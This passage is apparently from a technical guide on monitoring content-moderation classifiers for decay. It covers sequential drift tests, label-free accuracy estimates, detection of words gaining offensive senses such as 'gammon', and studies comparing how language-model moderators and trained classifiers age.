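With a *fixed test set*, the operator scores the same labelled posts every time. An unchanged classifier always gets the same result, however stale it has become, so a fixed set cannot reveal decay. A different result means that the software has changed. Wu and Resnick used a sample of about 3,460 comments from August 2021, which crowdworkers had labelled, to compare Perspective's scores before and after May 2022. Because the comments and labels were the same, the difference had to come from Perspective.

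A *rolling test set* consists of newly labelled posts from each period, like the audit sample above. It measures current performance but does not separate the possible causes of a change in performance, so operators need both kinds of test set. They can also run the relabelling test for changed standards by mixing some old posts into each audit without telling the annotators.

### Testing again and again

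A test at the 5% level is meant to be used once. If the tests are independent, an operator who repeats it every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and one who repeats it every week has a 93% chance. In a simulation in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021), rechecking an ordinary confidence bound as data came in also soon pushed the false alarm rate above the intended 10%. The usual correction, which divides the 5% among all the planned tests, makes real decay harder to detect.

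Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a *confidence sequence*, a bound that holds at every moment at once. They calculate an upper bound U on the classifier's original error rate and a lower bound L on its average error rate since deployment, which they update as labels arrive. The alarm goes off when

L > U + ε,

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, no matter how often the operator looks. The method also works with labels that arrive late, and it ignores changes in the text that do no harm.

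Averaging errors since deployment can delay the alarm. Suppose error is normal for 12 months and then jumps by 10 points, while ε is 5 points. The average will take another 12 months to exceed the tolerated level. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every time point and respond to the first alarm from any of them. If a new test starts each month at the 5% level, false alarms will be at least 20 months apart on average. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses testing by betting instead. The monitor places imaginary bets against the claim that the error rate is acceptable, at odds that are fair or unfavorable to the monitor if the claim is true. In that case, the probability of growing the initial stake twentyfold is at most 5%.

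Smaller operators can use a simpler rule and label a second sample after one bad monthly result. *Request-and-Reverify* (2018) has a similar two-stage structure, in which a second test checks the alarms raised by the first. If the two results were independent, requiring both to be bad would reduce false alarms from 5% of months to 0.25%. Real decay is also easier to miss when it has to show up in both samples, so the second sample should be larger than the first.

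### Estimating accuracy without labels

Some methods promise to estimate how accurate a classifier is on new data without any new labels. *Average Thresholded Confidence*, which Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced, works in two steps:

1. On old labelled data, find the confidence level t at which the share of posts below t equals the share that the classifier gets wrong.
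2. On new data, count the share of posts with confidence below t, and take that as the new error rate.

If the classifier was wrong on 10% of old posts and its confidence was below 0.8 on 10% of all old posts, then the threshold t is 0.8. If its confidence is below 0.8 on 14% of new posts, its estimated error rate on new posts is 14%.

In tests on a version of Civil Comments, these estimates differed from the true accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with 11 to 17 points for the other methods. An error of 7 points is still too large for this purpose, because much of the decay that an operator would want to detect is no larger than that.

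Garg and colleagues prove that old labelled data and new unlabelled text can determine a classifier's new accuracy only if some assumption about the drift also determines the new p(y | x), the probability of each label given the text. The usual assumption is that each text keeps its old label, but this fails when words change meaning. The classifier's confidence in a "gammon" post can stay the same after the correct label has changed, so the estimated error rate stays the same too.

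Prevalence estimates have the same weakness. Wu and Resnick compared two assumptions that let a researcher reuse old labels. One is that comments with a given score are toxic as often as before, and the other is that toxic comments get the same range of scores as before. The choice of assumption affected the results far more than sampling error did, and in late 2022 it determined whether Twitter or Reddit appeared more toxic. A word that turns into an insult violates both assumptions, because it adds toxic comments with low scores. Wu and Resnick suggest labelling a second sample from a later period to see which properties have stayed stable.

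Researchers have tried to get around the problem in several ways. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) looks for rising error with controlled false alarms. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates performance under gradual change and asks people to label the examples that contribute most to the uncertainty. The most useful approach for an operator who already has an audit sample is probably the one that Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, developed. Another model labels a large number of posts, and a few human labels correct its mistakes:

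estimated error = error on unlabelled posts according to the model's labels + (error according to people − error according to the model's labels, on the posts that people labelled).

For example, a classifier might have an error rate of 4% on recent posts when measured against a language model's labels. On the posts that people also labelled, its error rate is 5% against the language model's labels and 7% against the human labels. Adding this difference of 2 percentage points to the 4% gives a corrected estimate of 6%. The correction removes the bias even if the language model has missed a change in meaning, provided that the human-labelled posts are a fair sample of the recent posts.

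Zhang and colleagues tested this on images that they made gradually noisier, with one human label for every 15 unlabelled images. The error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. Their method, which combines human and machine labels, raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a method using only human labels. A method with no human labels never raised it. In a test on a language model that answered questions, the alarm came at about step 500 with their method and 530 with human labels alone. These gains are modest, so machine labels can supplement a human-labelled audit sample but not replace it. More accurate labelling models made the alarm earlier still. Neither test involved harmful text or changes in meaning.

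### A monitoring schedule

The schedule below assumes a service like the example above, with a prevalence of 6.6% and at least 100,000 posts a month.

| When | What to measure | Human labels | What an unusual result suggests |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Weekly | Text distance, mean score, share flagged and mean entropy, for the whole service and each large community | None | New topics, a change in the amount of abuse, or new users |
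| Weekly | Scores on a fixed set of 2,000 old posts | None | The software has changed |
| Weekly | Reports on unflagged posts and successful appeals, grouped by word | None beyond normal reviews | A word worth investigating |
| Weekly | Precision, from 100 random flagged posts, combined over four weeks | 100 | More false alarms, or fewer violations |
| Monthly | Recall and false-positive rate, from the audit sample by score band | 2,250 | Decay, if a second sample confirms it |
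| Monthly | Agreement with old labels on 200 old posts mixed into the audit | 200 | Annotators' standards have shifted |
| After a major event | Recall on 1,000 random posts about the event, compared with other posts from the same weeks | 1,000 | The classifier handles the new topic badly |

The operator should set the weekly monitors' thresholds from the service's own history, for example at a level that only one week in 50 exceeded during the past year. A fixed rule borrowed from another field may trigger alerts constantly or never. An unusual week is a reason to read some of the posts behind it or bring the next audit forward, but not to declare the classifier stale.

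Operators should not wait for the monthly audit when a major event occurs, such as an election, a war, an epidemic or the arrival of a large new community. The classifier may be failing on most posts about the event while those posts are still a small part of all posts. If a tenth of the posts about the event are violations, a random sample of 1,000 such posts will contain about 100 violations, enough to estimate a recall of 0.85 to within about 7 points. After a change in the platform's rules, annotators should relabel the affected old posts before the operator compares months.

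The operator should also decide in advance how large a fall in recall counts as staleness, weighing the harm from missed violations against the resources a refresh takes. If the operator sets the limit after seeing the results, it is too easy to explain away a bad month.

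## Finding words that have gained or lost an offensive sense

A monitor that covers all incoming text hardly reacts when a single word gains a new sense. *Lexical semantic change detection* instead compares how people used each word in two periods. The software can suggest words to check, but many of its suggestions are wrong, so people still have to read the posts that use them.

### How the software compares uses

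The usual method has four steps:

1. Collect sentences that contain the word from an older and a newer period.
2. Use a language model such as BERT to turn each use into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the surrounding words.
3. Measure the distance between uses, normally as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. Two uses in very similar contexts have a distance near 0.
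4. Summarise the distances as one score for the word, and rank words by score.

The results depend heavily on how the vectors for a word's uses are summarised. *Analysing Lexical Semantic Change with Contextualised Word Representations* (2020) proposed averaging the distances between all pairs of old and new uses, or sorting the uses into clusters and comparing how common each cluster is in the two periods. Another option is to average the vectors from each period and measure the distance between the two averages.

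Suppose an operator has 100 old uses of "gammon", all about ham, and 100 new ones, of which 95 are about ham and five are insults. Two uses in the same sense are 0.2 apart on average, and two uses in different senses are 0.8 apart. The average distance between old and new uses is then

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23.

Without the insults, the average distance would have been 0.20. A harmless change can easily have a larger effect than the insults. If half the new posts about ham discussed air fryers and were 0.3 from the old ones, the average would be 0.25 with no insults.

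The next table adds the assumptions that a ham post is 0.05 away from its closest match in the other period and that an insult is 0.7 away from its closest match among the old ham posts.

| Summary | No insults | 5% insults |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average distance between old and new uses | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Distance between the two average vectors | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance between clusters | 0.00 | 0.16 |
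| Average distance from each new use to its closest old use | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Clustering looks best here only because the example assumes the software puts the five insults in a cluster of their own. With so few insults, the software might group them with the ham posts and make separate clusters for roast ham and sandwiches.

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) developed the closest-match approach in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* because an ordinary average mostly reflects a word's most common uses. New uses without a close old match suggest that the word has gained a sense, and old uses without a close new match suggest that it has lost one. However, a single insult among the old uses could match all five new insults and hide the change. A variant that allows each use only one match avoids this.

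Goworek and Dubossarsky tested how well each measure ranked words in seven languages by the amount of change people saw in them. With a model trained to distinguish word senses, the one-partner variant reached an average correlation of 0.69 after they simplified the vectors, compared with 0.64 for each of the two standard averages. The test words came from general vocabulary, so the results don't show how well the measures find new insults. An operator can also skip the summary and read the new uses farthest from any old one, which in the example would be the five insults.

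### A search for words that changed between 2019 and 2020

McGillivray and colleagues compiled their 21 words largely by hand. They searched existing lists of offensive words for ones with both a harmless and an offensive definition, looked for others in online slang dictionaries, and used the dictionaries to estimate when each offensive sense appeared. They kept a word only if its offensive use was more common in their 2020 sample of tweets than in their 2019 sample.

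They describe the list as words that gained or lost an offensive meaning, but all 21 gained one. Most of the senses weren't new either. They date 19 of the 21 to 2018 or earlier, so the list mainly records insults that became more common. Some of the dates are also far too late. One racist insult is dated 2011, although it is generations older.

To see whether software could find these words, McGillivray and colleagues matched each with a stable word of similar frequency. Their software made only one vector per word for each year, which averages the word's senses together. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 87% of the changed words and none of the stable ones. But the median score for the rest of the vocabulary was 0.52, so the same threshold would have flagged more than half of all words in a real search. The software also excluded words with fewer than ten uses, such as "gammon", which appeared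 four times in the 2019 sample and six in the 2020 sample.

They then gave a classifier information about change in every word, not just the 21. For each word they calculated

polarity change = (negative share in 2020 − negative share in 2019) ÷ negative share in 2019,

where the negative share is the proportion of tweets containing the word that had a negative tone. If that share rose from 20% to 50%, the polarity change would be 1.5. They multiplied this by the word's semantic change score, say 0.6, to get 0.9, and gave each tweet the highest value among its words. The classifier also received the highest polarity change on its own and the average length of any listed offensive words in the tweet.

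The classifier trained on 13,240 tweets from late 2018 and 2019, and its test set was 3,887 tweets from 2020.

| System | Training tweets | Precision, offensive | Recall, offensive | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 2018–2019 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| With word-change information | 2018–2019 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Original | 2020 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Both systems in the last two rows have a macro F1 of 0.91, so the word-change information seems to have made up for the older training data. However, the gain came from fewer false alarms. Recognising new insults should have raised recall, which stayed at 0.93. McGillivray and colleagues also removed some of the original system's sentiment features and added word length, which has nothing to do with change over time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that detecting semantic change helped the classifier find new insults.

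### HALTT

To build their lexicon, HALTT, Franzese and colleagues searched texts from a much longer period for words that had gained or lost an offensive sense while keeping a harmless one. They used about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964 and a similar number of online posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them from extremist forums.

| Stage | Entries left |
|---|---:|
| Combine nine lists of abusive and offensive words | 21,263 |
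| Remove very short words, plurals and words without a suitable Wiktionary entry | 6,696 |
| Keep words with both neutral and offensive definitions, no more than 30 definitions, at least four uses in each archive and at most 100,000 in total | 2,503 |
| Have a small language model check the definitions without seeing the word | 522 |
| Have two larger models judge each word by past and present standards | 23 |
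| Have people read the definitions and up to ten uses from each archive | 19 |

They hid the word from the small model because language models tend to classify a word that is offensive today as having always been offensive. When they also showed the model example quotations, it kept 2,427 words instead of 522.

For the next stage, Franzese and colleagues asked two versions of Google's Gemini 3 to judge the words as an early 20th-century linguist and, separately, as a modern one. A word counted as changed if a model called it offensive in one role but not in the other. Two runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their changed words on average, and runs of different models shared about 5%. Because the results were so unstable, the researchers ran each model ten times and pooled its results, which gave 48 words for one model and 36 for the other. They kept the 23 words that appeared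 in both pools. Random selections of 48 and 36 words from 522 would share only about three, so the overlap was not just chance, but a lexicon based on a single run would have depended largely on chance.

Franzese and colleagues also tracked five words that they already knew had changed, and all five remained after every stage. The result for "snowflake" means little, because the instructions for the historical role named it as a word that was not offensive. They also named "retarded", which is in the final lexicon too.

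The 19 words have 117 senses, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. Every word moved from neutral to offensive. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, since newspaper editors kept most insults out of print while the modern archive contains many. For example, people were calling strikebreakers scabs long before 1964, so the difference between the archives is little evidence of when "scab" became an insult. HALTT gives no yearly rate of change and can't show whether more words gain an offensive sense than lose one.

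The lexicon is more useful as a source of test words. Franzese and colleagues suggest checking whether a classifier flags harmless uses and misses derogatory ones, but they have not run such a test. The entries would need checking first. For example, the lexicon defines "knacker", but its frequency table gives counts for "knocker".

### Looking up new terms on the web

A classifier could also look up an unfamiliar term when it appears. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, tried this with Chinese terms that look harmless, such as "Android", used to insult someone seen as low-status. They collected candidates from slang websites, earlier data sets and comments on the social network Weibo. For each term, they used a language model to determine from the top nine Google results whether it had an accepted harmful meaning. Four people then checked the results in two rounds,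 and the final list had 974 terms.

They then trained a small language model to pick out an unfamiliar term, search the web for it and use the results to judge the whole sentence. Its 1,595 training examples included 484 harmful sentences with terms from the list. The test set had 490 harmful sentences with listed terms and 134 harmless sentences with new terms. The other systems in this table could not search the web.

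| System | Harmful sentences found | All sentences classified correctly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perspective | 5.9% | 25.8% |
| Small model before training | 62.1% | 70.4% |
| Small model trained without search | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Small model trained with search | 92.9% | 94.1% |

Most of the improvement came from training, which alone raised detection of harmful sentences by 25.5 percentage points. Search added another 5.2. Search helped more with terms that the model could not explain before training, raising detection from 85.2% to 94.1%. It can also correct the model's reasoning. For example, the model trained without search correctly flagged a phrase that literally means "ice deep underground" and sounds like the Chinese for "mentally ill", but explained it as a remark about emotional coldness.

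From the published scores, the full system missed 35 harmful sentences and wrongly flagged only two harmless ones. Cui and colleagues describe three kinds of error:

- The system knew that "little fairy" could be derogatory, but the playful wording around it made the sentence seem harmless.
- It understood a coded term for gay films but did not treat distributing them as illegal, as the label required.
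- It cut the sentence in the wrong place and searched for a meaningless string. The string it chose included the right term about 91% of the time and matched it exactly about 75% of the time.

The test was probably easier than real moderation. A language model wrote the example sentences so that only the listed term carried the harmful meaning. The labels were also based partly on Google results, and the system then searched Google to predict them. A live service would have to handle insults not yet explained on any public web page, which may include the newest ones and those used only in a small community.

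Operators elsewhere should check the labels before copying them, because Cui and colleagues count political allusions as harmful. Their instructions to the labelling model give "river crab", a Chinese joke about censorship, as an example of a sensitive topic.

### Extending a word list automatically

Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025), in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, looked for words that people use in similar contexts to known insults. They cut six public lists down to 749 words, removing entries such as "India", which would have led the software to suggest other countries' names. They then collected every word whose vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with a word on the list. People checked all the candidates and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant. Depending on the type of vector, the final lists had 1,006, 1,010 or 1,433 words.

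One classifier's accuracy rose from 79% to 85% with the longest list. But Ali and colleagues trained and tested it on the same collection of tweets, so the result shows that a longer list helps, not that keeping a list up to date does. They also report that an older classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 76% on a different collection, and attribute the fall to changing language. The two collections date from about the same time and use different labels, so the fall isn't good evidence that the classifier went out of date.

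They also ran their best system on 76,378 tweets from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 663, a commercial service flagged 678, and both flagged 598 of the same tweets. Many of the 65 tweets that only their system flagged contained newer words such as "sigma" and "karen". But in one tweet they present as a success, the writer cheerfully calls themselves a sexist slang word. Their system also missed a tweet with the insult "halfwits", which was not on the list.

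This approach suits newly coined insults better than old words with new senses. Nearly every use of "covidiot" is an insult, so its vector should resemble those of other insults. But if 95% of the uses of "gammon" are about ham, a single vector for the word will resemble the vector for "bacon".

### How often the leads are false

The share of suggested words that people reject varies widely, partly because some researchers filter the suggestions more than others before anyone reads them. In *Lexical Semantic Change Discovery*, Kurtyigit, Park and colleagues (2021) searched German texts for words whose meaning had changed between the 19th century and 1946–1990. Annotators compared up to 25 uses of each of 75 words from each period and found that 48% of the words had gained or lost a sense.

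| Search | What people checked | Rejected |
|---|---|---:|
| Kurtyigit and colleagues | 75 German words, for any change of sense | 52% |
| Ali and colleagues | Words used like known insults | 36% |
| Franzese and colleagues | The last 23 words, after heavy filtering | 17% |

Some of the German words counted as unchanged may have had a rare new sense. Kurtyigit and colleagues counted a word as changed only if at least three of its 25 newer uses had a new sense. If 5% of a word's uses have the new sense, a sample of 25 will contain three or more only about one time in eight. Many of the words that did change, though, would be useless to a moderator, such as a German word for "emergence" that had also come to mean "production".

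A search for new insults over one year should have a much higher share of false leads, because far fewer words will have changed. Suppose 20 words out of 10,000 have gained an offensive sense, and the software flags 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag 16 words correctly and 499 wrongly, so 97% of its leads will be false.

Changes in topic cause many of the false positives in searches for words whose meaning has changed. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite a 2025 study by Umarova and colleagues, in which many of the highest-scoring words in full-vocabulary searches reflected a change of subject or type of text. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, also found that methods that represent each use of a word as a separate vector often gave high scores to words with no real change in sense. A few fixed phrases can also give a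 word a high score. In *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (2026), "face" scored highly mainly because of phrases such as "face value" and "face cream".

Checking every word by hand is impractical. *LSCDiscovery* (2022), a contest on Spanish, asked teams to rank 4,385 words but had people annotate only 100, and dropped 20 of those because the annotators disagreed too much.

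### A working routine

An operator can combine these methods in five steps.

The first step is to list words that may have gained or lost an offensive sense. Candidates can come from change scores, resemblance to known insults, new slang dictionary entries, and user reports and appeals that mention the same word. The operator should search large communities separately, because an insult that is common in one forum may be very rare across the whole service. It should base the length of the list on how many people are available to read posts, not on a fixed score.

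**2. Reading sampled uses.** If 5% of a word's recent uses are insults, a random sample of 60 uses has about a 95% chance of containing at least one insult, and a sample of 125 has about a 95% chance of containing at least three. Franzese and colleagues read at most ten uses from each archive, and a sample of ten would have about a 60% chance of containing no insults. Reading 60 uses for each of 20 candidate words means reading 1,200 posts. The reader can start with the uses least similar to any older use, but needs the random sample to estimate how common the new sense is. Software cannot yet safely replace the reader. Aloraini and colleagues tested systems for telling slang from ordinary uses of the same word, and the best had an F1 of 92% for ordinary uses but only 72% for slang.

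**3. Consulting speakers.** None of the four studies of offensive words described above reports asking the people those words target. Annotators from outside a community can easily miss an insult or mistake a friendly use for abuse, especially if the group has begun to reclaim the word. The operator should pay several people from the targeted community, and people familiar with the forum where the word appeared, to explain who uses it, to whom and in what tone. The operator should also record any disagreement among them.

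The fourth step is to record each sense in its own dated entry, with a definition, an example, the communities that use it, its share of the latest sample and the date of the next review. The operator should record the earliest example found on the service separately from any earlier evidence elsewhere, because the date of that example may only show when someone started looking. The operator should also record whether the current rules prohibit the sense. For example, "gammon" is an insult, but many platforms allow insults about political views.

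The fifth step is to write pairs of test sentences that use the word on the same topic, once harmlessly and once offensively. If the topics differed, a classifier could pass by treating every post about food as harmless and every post about politics as abuse.

| Topic | Harmless use | Offensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Food | "The gammon at the next table smelled wonderful." | "The gammon at the next table shouted at the waiter." |
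| Politics | "The minister served gammon at the campaign lunch." | "Only a gammon would vote for that minister." |

A pair should count as correct only if the classifier gets both sentences right. A classifier that ignores the new sense and marks every sentence as harmless would get half of the sentences right but none of the pairs. For words that have lost an offensive sense, the pair can contrast the new use with any remaining hostile use, as in "that trick was sick" and "you're sick in the head".

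Ten sentence pairs for each of 20 words would give 200 pairs, enough to estimate the share a classifier gets right to within about 7 percentage points on sentences of that kind. Some pairs should come from real posts, reworded to protect the writers, because invented sentences tend to make the meaning too obvious. The operator should keep all the pairs out of the training data and run them on both the old and the new classifier before each update. If the new classifier catches more of the insults but starts flagging recipes that use the word, it has learned to flag the word rather than distinguish its senses.

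## Whether large language models go stale more slowly

Most of the decay measured so far was in classifiers trained on a few thousand labelled posts. An operator can instead give a large language model the platform's written rules along with each post. Such a model has learned from far more text than any labelled collection, so it might go out of date more slowly. The published tests don't settle this, mainly because few use words or posts known to be newer than the model's training data.

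### What can age in each system

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic arrangement. Software joins an instruction I, the policy P and the post C into a single prompt, and the model estimates

p(violation | I, P, C).

The platform acts if this probability exceeds a threshold. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model of this kind, calls the ability to apply different policies *steerability*. An operator can change a steerable model's rules by editing the policy text, whereas an ordinary classifier needs new labels and retraining.

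A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date when its training text ends. The operator usually can't move it.

| What can age | Small classifier trained on labelled posts | Language model given a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Become wrong when rules or standards change | Not needed for each rule, but any past decisions in the prompt can become wrong |
| Vocabulary | Mostly limited to the labelled posts and any earlier pretraining | Covers far more text, but nothing after the cutoff |
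| Knowledge of people and events | Same limits as vocabulary | Same limits as vocabulary |
| Policy | Fixed in the labels | Current if the operator keeps the text current, but may not mention a new usage |

Editing the policy doesn't change the model's vocabulary. A rule against insulting people for their political views doesn't help detect "gammon" as an insult if the model interprets the word as ham.

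### Why decay might be slower, and why it might not

A language model may have learned a rare insult from slang dictionaries or forum arguments long before the word appears in a platform's labelled data. It can also use context to interpret an insult it has never seen. If a post describes a gammon shouting at a waiter, for example, the word probably refers to a person. This is consistent with Jin and colleagues' experiment, in which the untrained model did better on later tweets while the trained classifiers did worse.

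New rules also need fewer labels. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) uses one model to turn each post into a text summary and another to judge the summary against the policy. A judging model trained without any real examples of violations came within 0.2% of the F1 of one trained on the full data. A platform could therefore start to enforce a new rule before it had collected many violations.

The opposing argument is that language models learn most from the uses of a word that appear most often in their training text. A year after "gammon" became an insult, that text still contained decades of recipes for the meat. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that classifiers rely too heavily on such older associations and so miss newer ones.

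Models make the same kind of error in reverse on old books. For *Chronoberg*, Hegde, Paul and colleagues (2025) assembled 25,061 English books published between 1750 and 2000 and ran modern hate detectors on them. The detectors flagged a sentence about clothes, "Black should never be worn at a wedding", and one about people carrying bundles of sticks, which used an old word for a bundle that is now an anti-gay slur. Franzese and colleagues hid the words from their model to avoid this error. In all these cases, the model reads a word in its most familiar sense, whether that sense is older or newer than the text.

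Hegde and colleagues also trained language models with 1.4 billion parameters on the books, one 50-year period after another. They measured *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts the next word less well. After training on the last period, perplexity on text from 1750–1799 rose by 13% for sentences whose words had kept their emotional tone, and by 34% for sentences with words whose tone had changed. Perplexity also rose when the models predicted later text. From the first period to the last, it rose by 27% for sentences with stable words, and by more for those with words that had shifted.

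Changed meanings therefore cause difficulties beyond those of unfamiliar old prose, which supports the argument about familiar senses. But the experiment does not show how much accuracy a moderation model would lose in a year or two, because it covers a jump of two centuries, uses small models, and measures perplexity rather than how well a model recognises abuse.

### GPT-4o on six years of Reddit posts

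The most widely relevant test is *Hatevolution*, in which Di Bonaventura and colleagues evaluated 20 models, from small classifiers to GPT-4o, on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. They asked the generative models to label each post "respectful" or "toxic" without giving them a policy or examples. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.7619 in 2017 to 0.6032 in 2022.

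Ageing after the training cutoff can't explain this, because GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023 and every post was older than that.

A change in prevalence explains most of the fall. The paper doesn't give the share of hateful posts in each year, but its scores reveal it approximately. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, never correctly flagged a hateful post. If a model calls every post harmless and a share s of the posts really are harmless, its F1 on harmless posts is

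F1 = 2s ÷ (1 + s), so s = F1 ÷ (2 − F1).

FLAN-T5-small's F1 on harmless posts rose from 0.671 to 0.828, which implies that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% to 29%. Combining these shares with GPT-4o's two F1 scores gives its recall and false-positive rate. The number of posts can also be worked out from the scores, because several models' figures fit the same totals.

| GPT-4o | 2017 | 2022 |
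|---|---:|---:|
| Posts, inferred | 120 | 719 |
| Hateful share, inferred | 50% | 29% |
| F1, hateful posts | 0.762 | 0.603 |
| F1, harmless posts | 0.737 | 0.742 |
| Recall, inferred | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| False-positive rate, inferred | 0.30 | 0.36 |

GPT-4o found about four-fifths of the hateful posts in both years. Its F1 would have been about 0.75 with the 2022 recall and false-positive rate but the 2017 prevalence of hateful posts. The change in prevalence therefore accounts for 80% to 90% of the fall in F1, depending on which year's rates the calculation starts from. The rest comes from a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.30 to 0.36, which could easily be chance because the 2017 sample had only about 60 harmless posts.

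Most of the other models' scores also fell on hateful posts and rose on harmless ones. Di Bonaventura and colleagues interpret this as a failure to keep up with new usage, but a falling share of hateful posts would produce the same pattern. Perspective's recall, calculated the same way, was 35% in 2017 and 34% in 2022.

GPT-3.5-turbo's training data ended in September 2021, so the posts from 2022 were new to it but not to GPT-4o. Between 2021 and 2022, GPT-3.5-turbo's macro F1 fell by 0.043, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.014. This difference is consistent with an effect of the knowledge cutoff, but GPT-3.5-turbo's score had already moved by about 0.03 between most earlier years, when every post was older than its cutoff.

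### New words in old sentences

In the other experiment, described earlier, Di Bonaventura and colleagues put recent coinages into 341 sentences. Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o changed its label more often than several smaller and older models.

The words date from 2020 to 2023, so the results can also be compared before and after the training cutoff. GPT-3.5-turbo changed its label for 12.4% of the pairs with words from 2020, which could have been in its training data, and for 12.4% of those with words from 2022, which could not. For 2021, it was 21.8%. Label changes were not obviously more common for words from after the cutoff, but with only about 90 pairs a year, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

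Changed labels are an imperfect measure of error. A model can mislabel the original sentence and then label the new one correctly. A model that gives every sentence the same label will never show a change, which is why OpenAI's moderation service had a rate of zero. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also did not compare the newly coined words with ordinary synonyms, which might have changed some labels too.

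Only about 47 pairs used an existing word in a new sense, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles. Models changed their labels slightly less often for these (5.3% on average) than for new words (6.4%). But "ice" is not an insult in this sense, so the result is weak evidence about insults like "gammon".

### Whether ordinary benchmarks mislead

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also tested whether models that do well on fixed hate speech benchmarks do well on changing language. They compared how models ranked on four benchmarks with how they ranked in the two experiments. Seven of the eight published correlations are negative, ranging from −0.07 to −0.31, and the eighth is 0.19. They conclude that fixed benchmarks don't reliably show how well a model handles changing language. But every 90% confidence interval includes zero, so there might be no relationship, or a weak positive one.

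The coefficients also don't match the scores in the paper's tables. Ranking the 20 models by their published F1 scores gives eight positive correlations, between 0.57 and 0.75. For example, the three models with the lowest scores on HateCheck, one of the benchmarks, are among the four lowest on the Reddit posts. Based on the published scores, models that do well on fixed benchmarks usually do well on the dated posts too.

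Three RoBERTa classifiers trained on successive rounds of deliberately difficult examples were exceptions. They took the top three places on HateCheck but came ninth to eleventh on the Reddit posts. So an operator should still test a model on recent posts from its own service, especially if the model's training data resembles the benchmark.

### Tests from 2026

Newer models do much better than some deployed systems. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues collected posts from the social network Bluesky between March and December 2025 and labelled 4,000 of them by Bluesky's policy. The table shows results on 1,000 random posts, 2.7% of which violated the policy. The models received the complete policy.

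| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The sample held only about 27 violations, so the differences between the language models are uncertain, but their advantage over Bluesky's system in finding violations is too large to be due to chance.

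Including detailed rules helped more than including the policy's purpose. Adding the rules to the list of labels roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Llama Guard, a language model specialised for safety, scored 0.14, against 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and it still scored lower when given the full policy. A model built for moderation can thus be harder to update through its instructions than a general one.

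These results measure current performance, not how it changes over time. The main comparisons are between kinds of post rather than between dates, and many of the labels concern sexual or graphic images, where new insults hardly matter.

*Prompting Across Time* (Hoeken, Spliethoff and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on much older text. The models classified Early Modern English invective better than modern hate speech, although the language was less familiar. Hoeken and colleagues attribute this to clearer boundaries between the labels in the historical collection. If they are right, a vague rule can hurt classification more than unfamiliar vocabulary does. Decision rules and examples again had the largest effects, while longer definitions mattered less.

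Smaller classifiers trained on labelled examples still outperformed the language models in that study. OpenAI reports a similar limit for gpt-oss-safeguard, its open-weight models that classify text using a policy the developer supplies. According to its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform these models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them where labels are scarce, the subject is nuanced and speed matters less.

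A system that decays more slowly can still be the worse choice for a while if it starts with a lower score. Suppose a trained classifier starts with an F1 of 0.80 and loses 0.01 a month, while a language model starts at 0.72 and loses 0.002 a month. The language model would overtake the classifier only after ten months, and regularly retraining the classifier could prevent that. These rates are invented because nobody has measured them side by side on harmful text.

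### Adding recent definitions

If a model doesn't know a word, the operator can put a definition in the prompt. *Retrieval* automates this by searching a glossary, a store of past decisions or the web for material relevant to each post. In the Chinese test described earlier, training a model to search the web raised detection of harmful sentences by about five percentage points.

Definitions can fail when a model has to judge how a writer is using a known word. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models and moderation systems, along with Perspective, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the majority judged the slur to be reclaimed in about 59% of posts. Agreement between the models and these majority labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.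 WildGuard, a system built to check requests to chatbots, flagged every post with a reclaimed slur.

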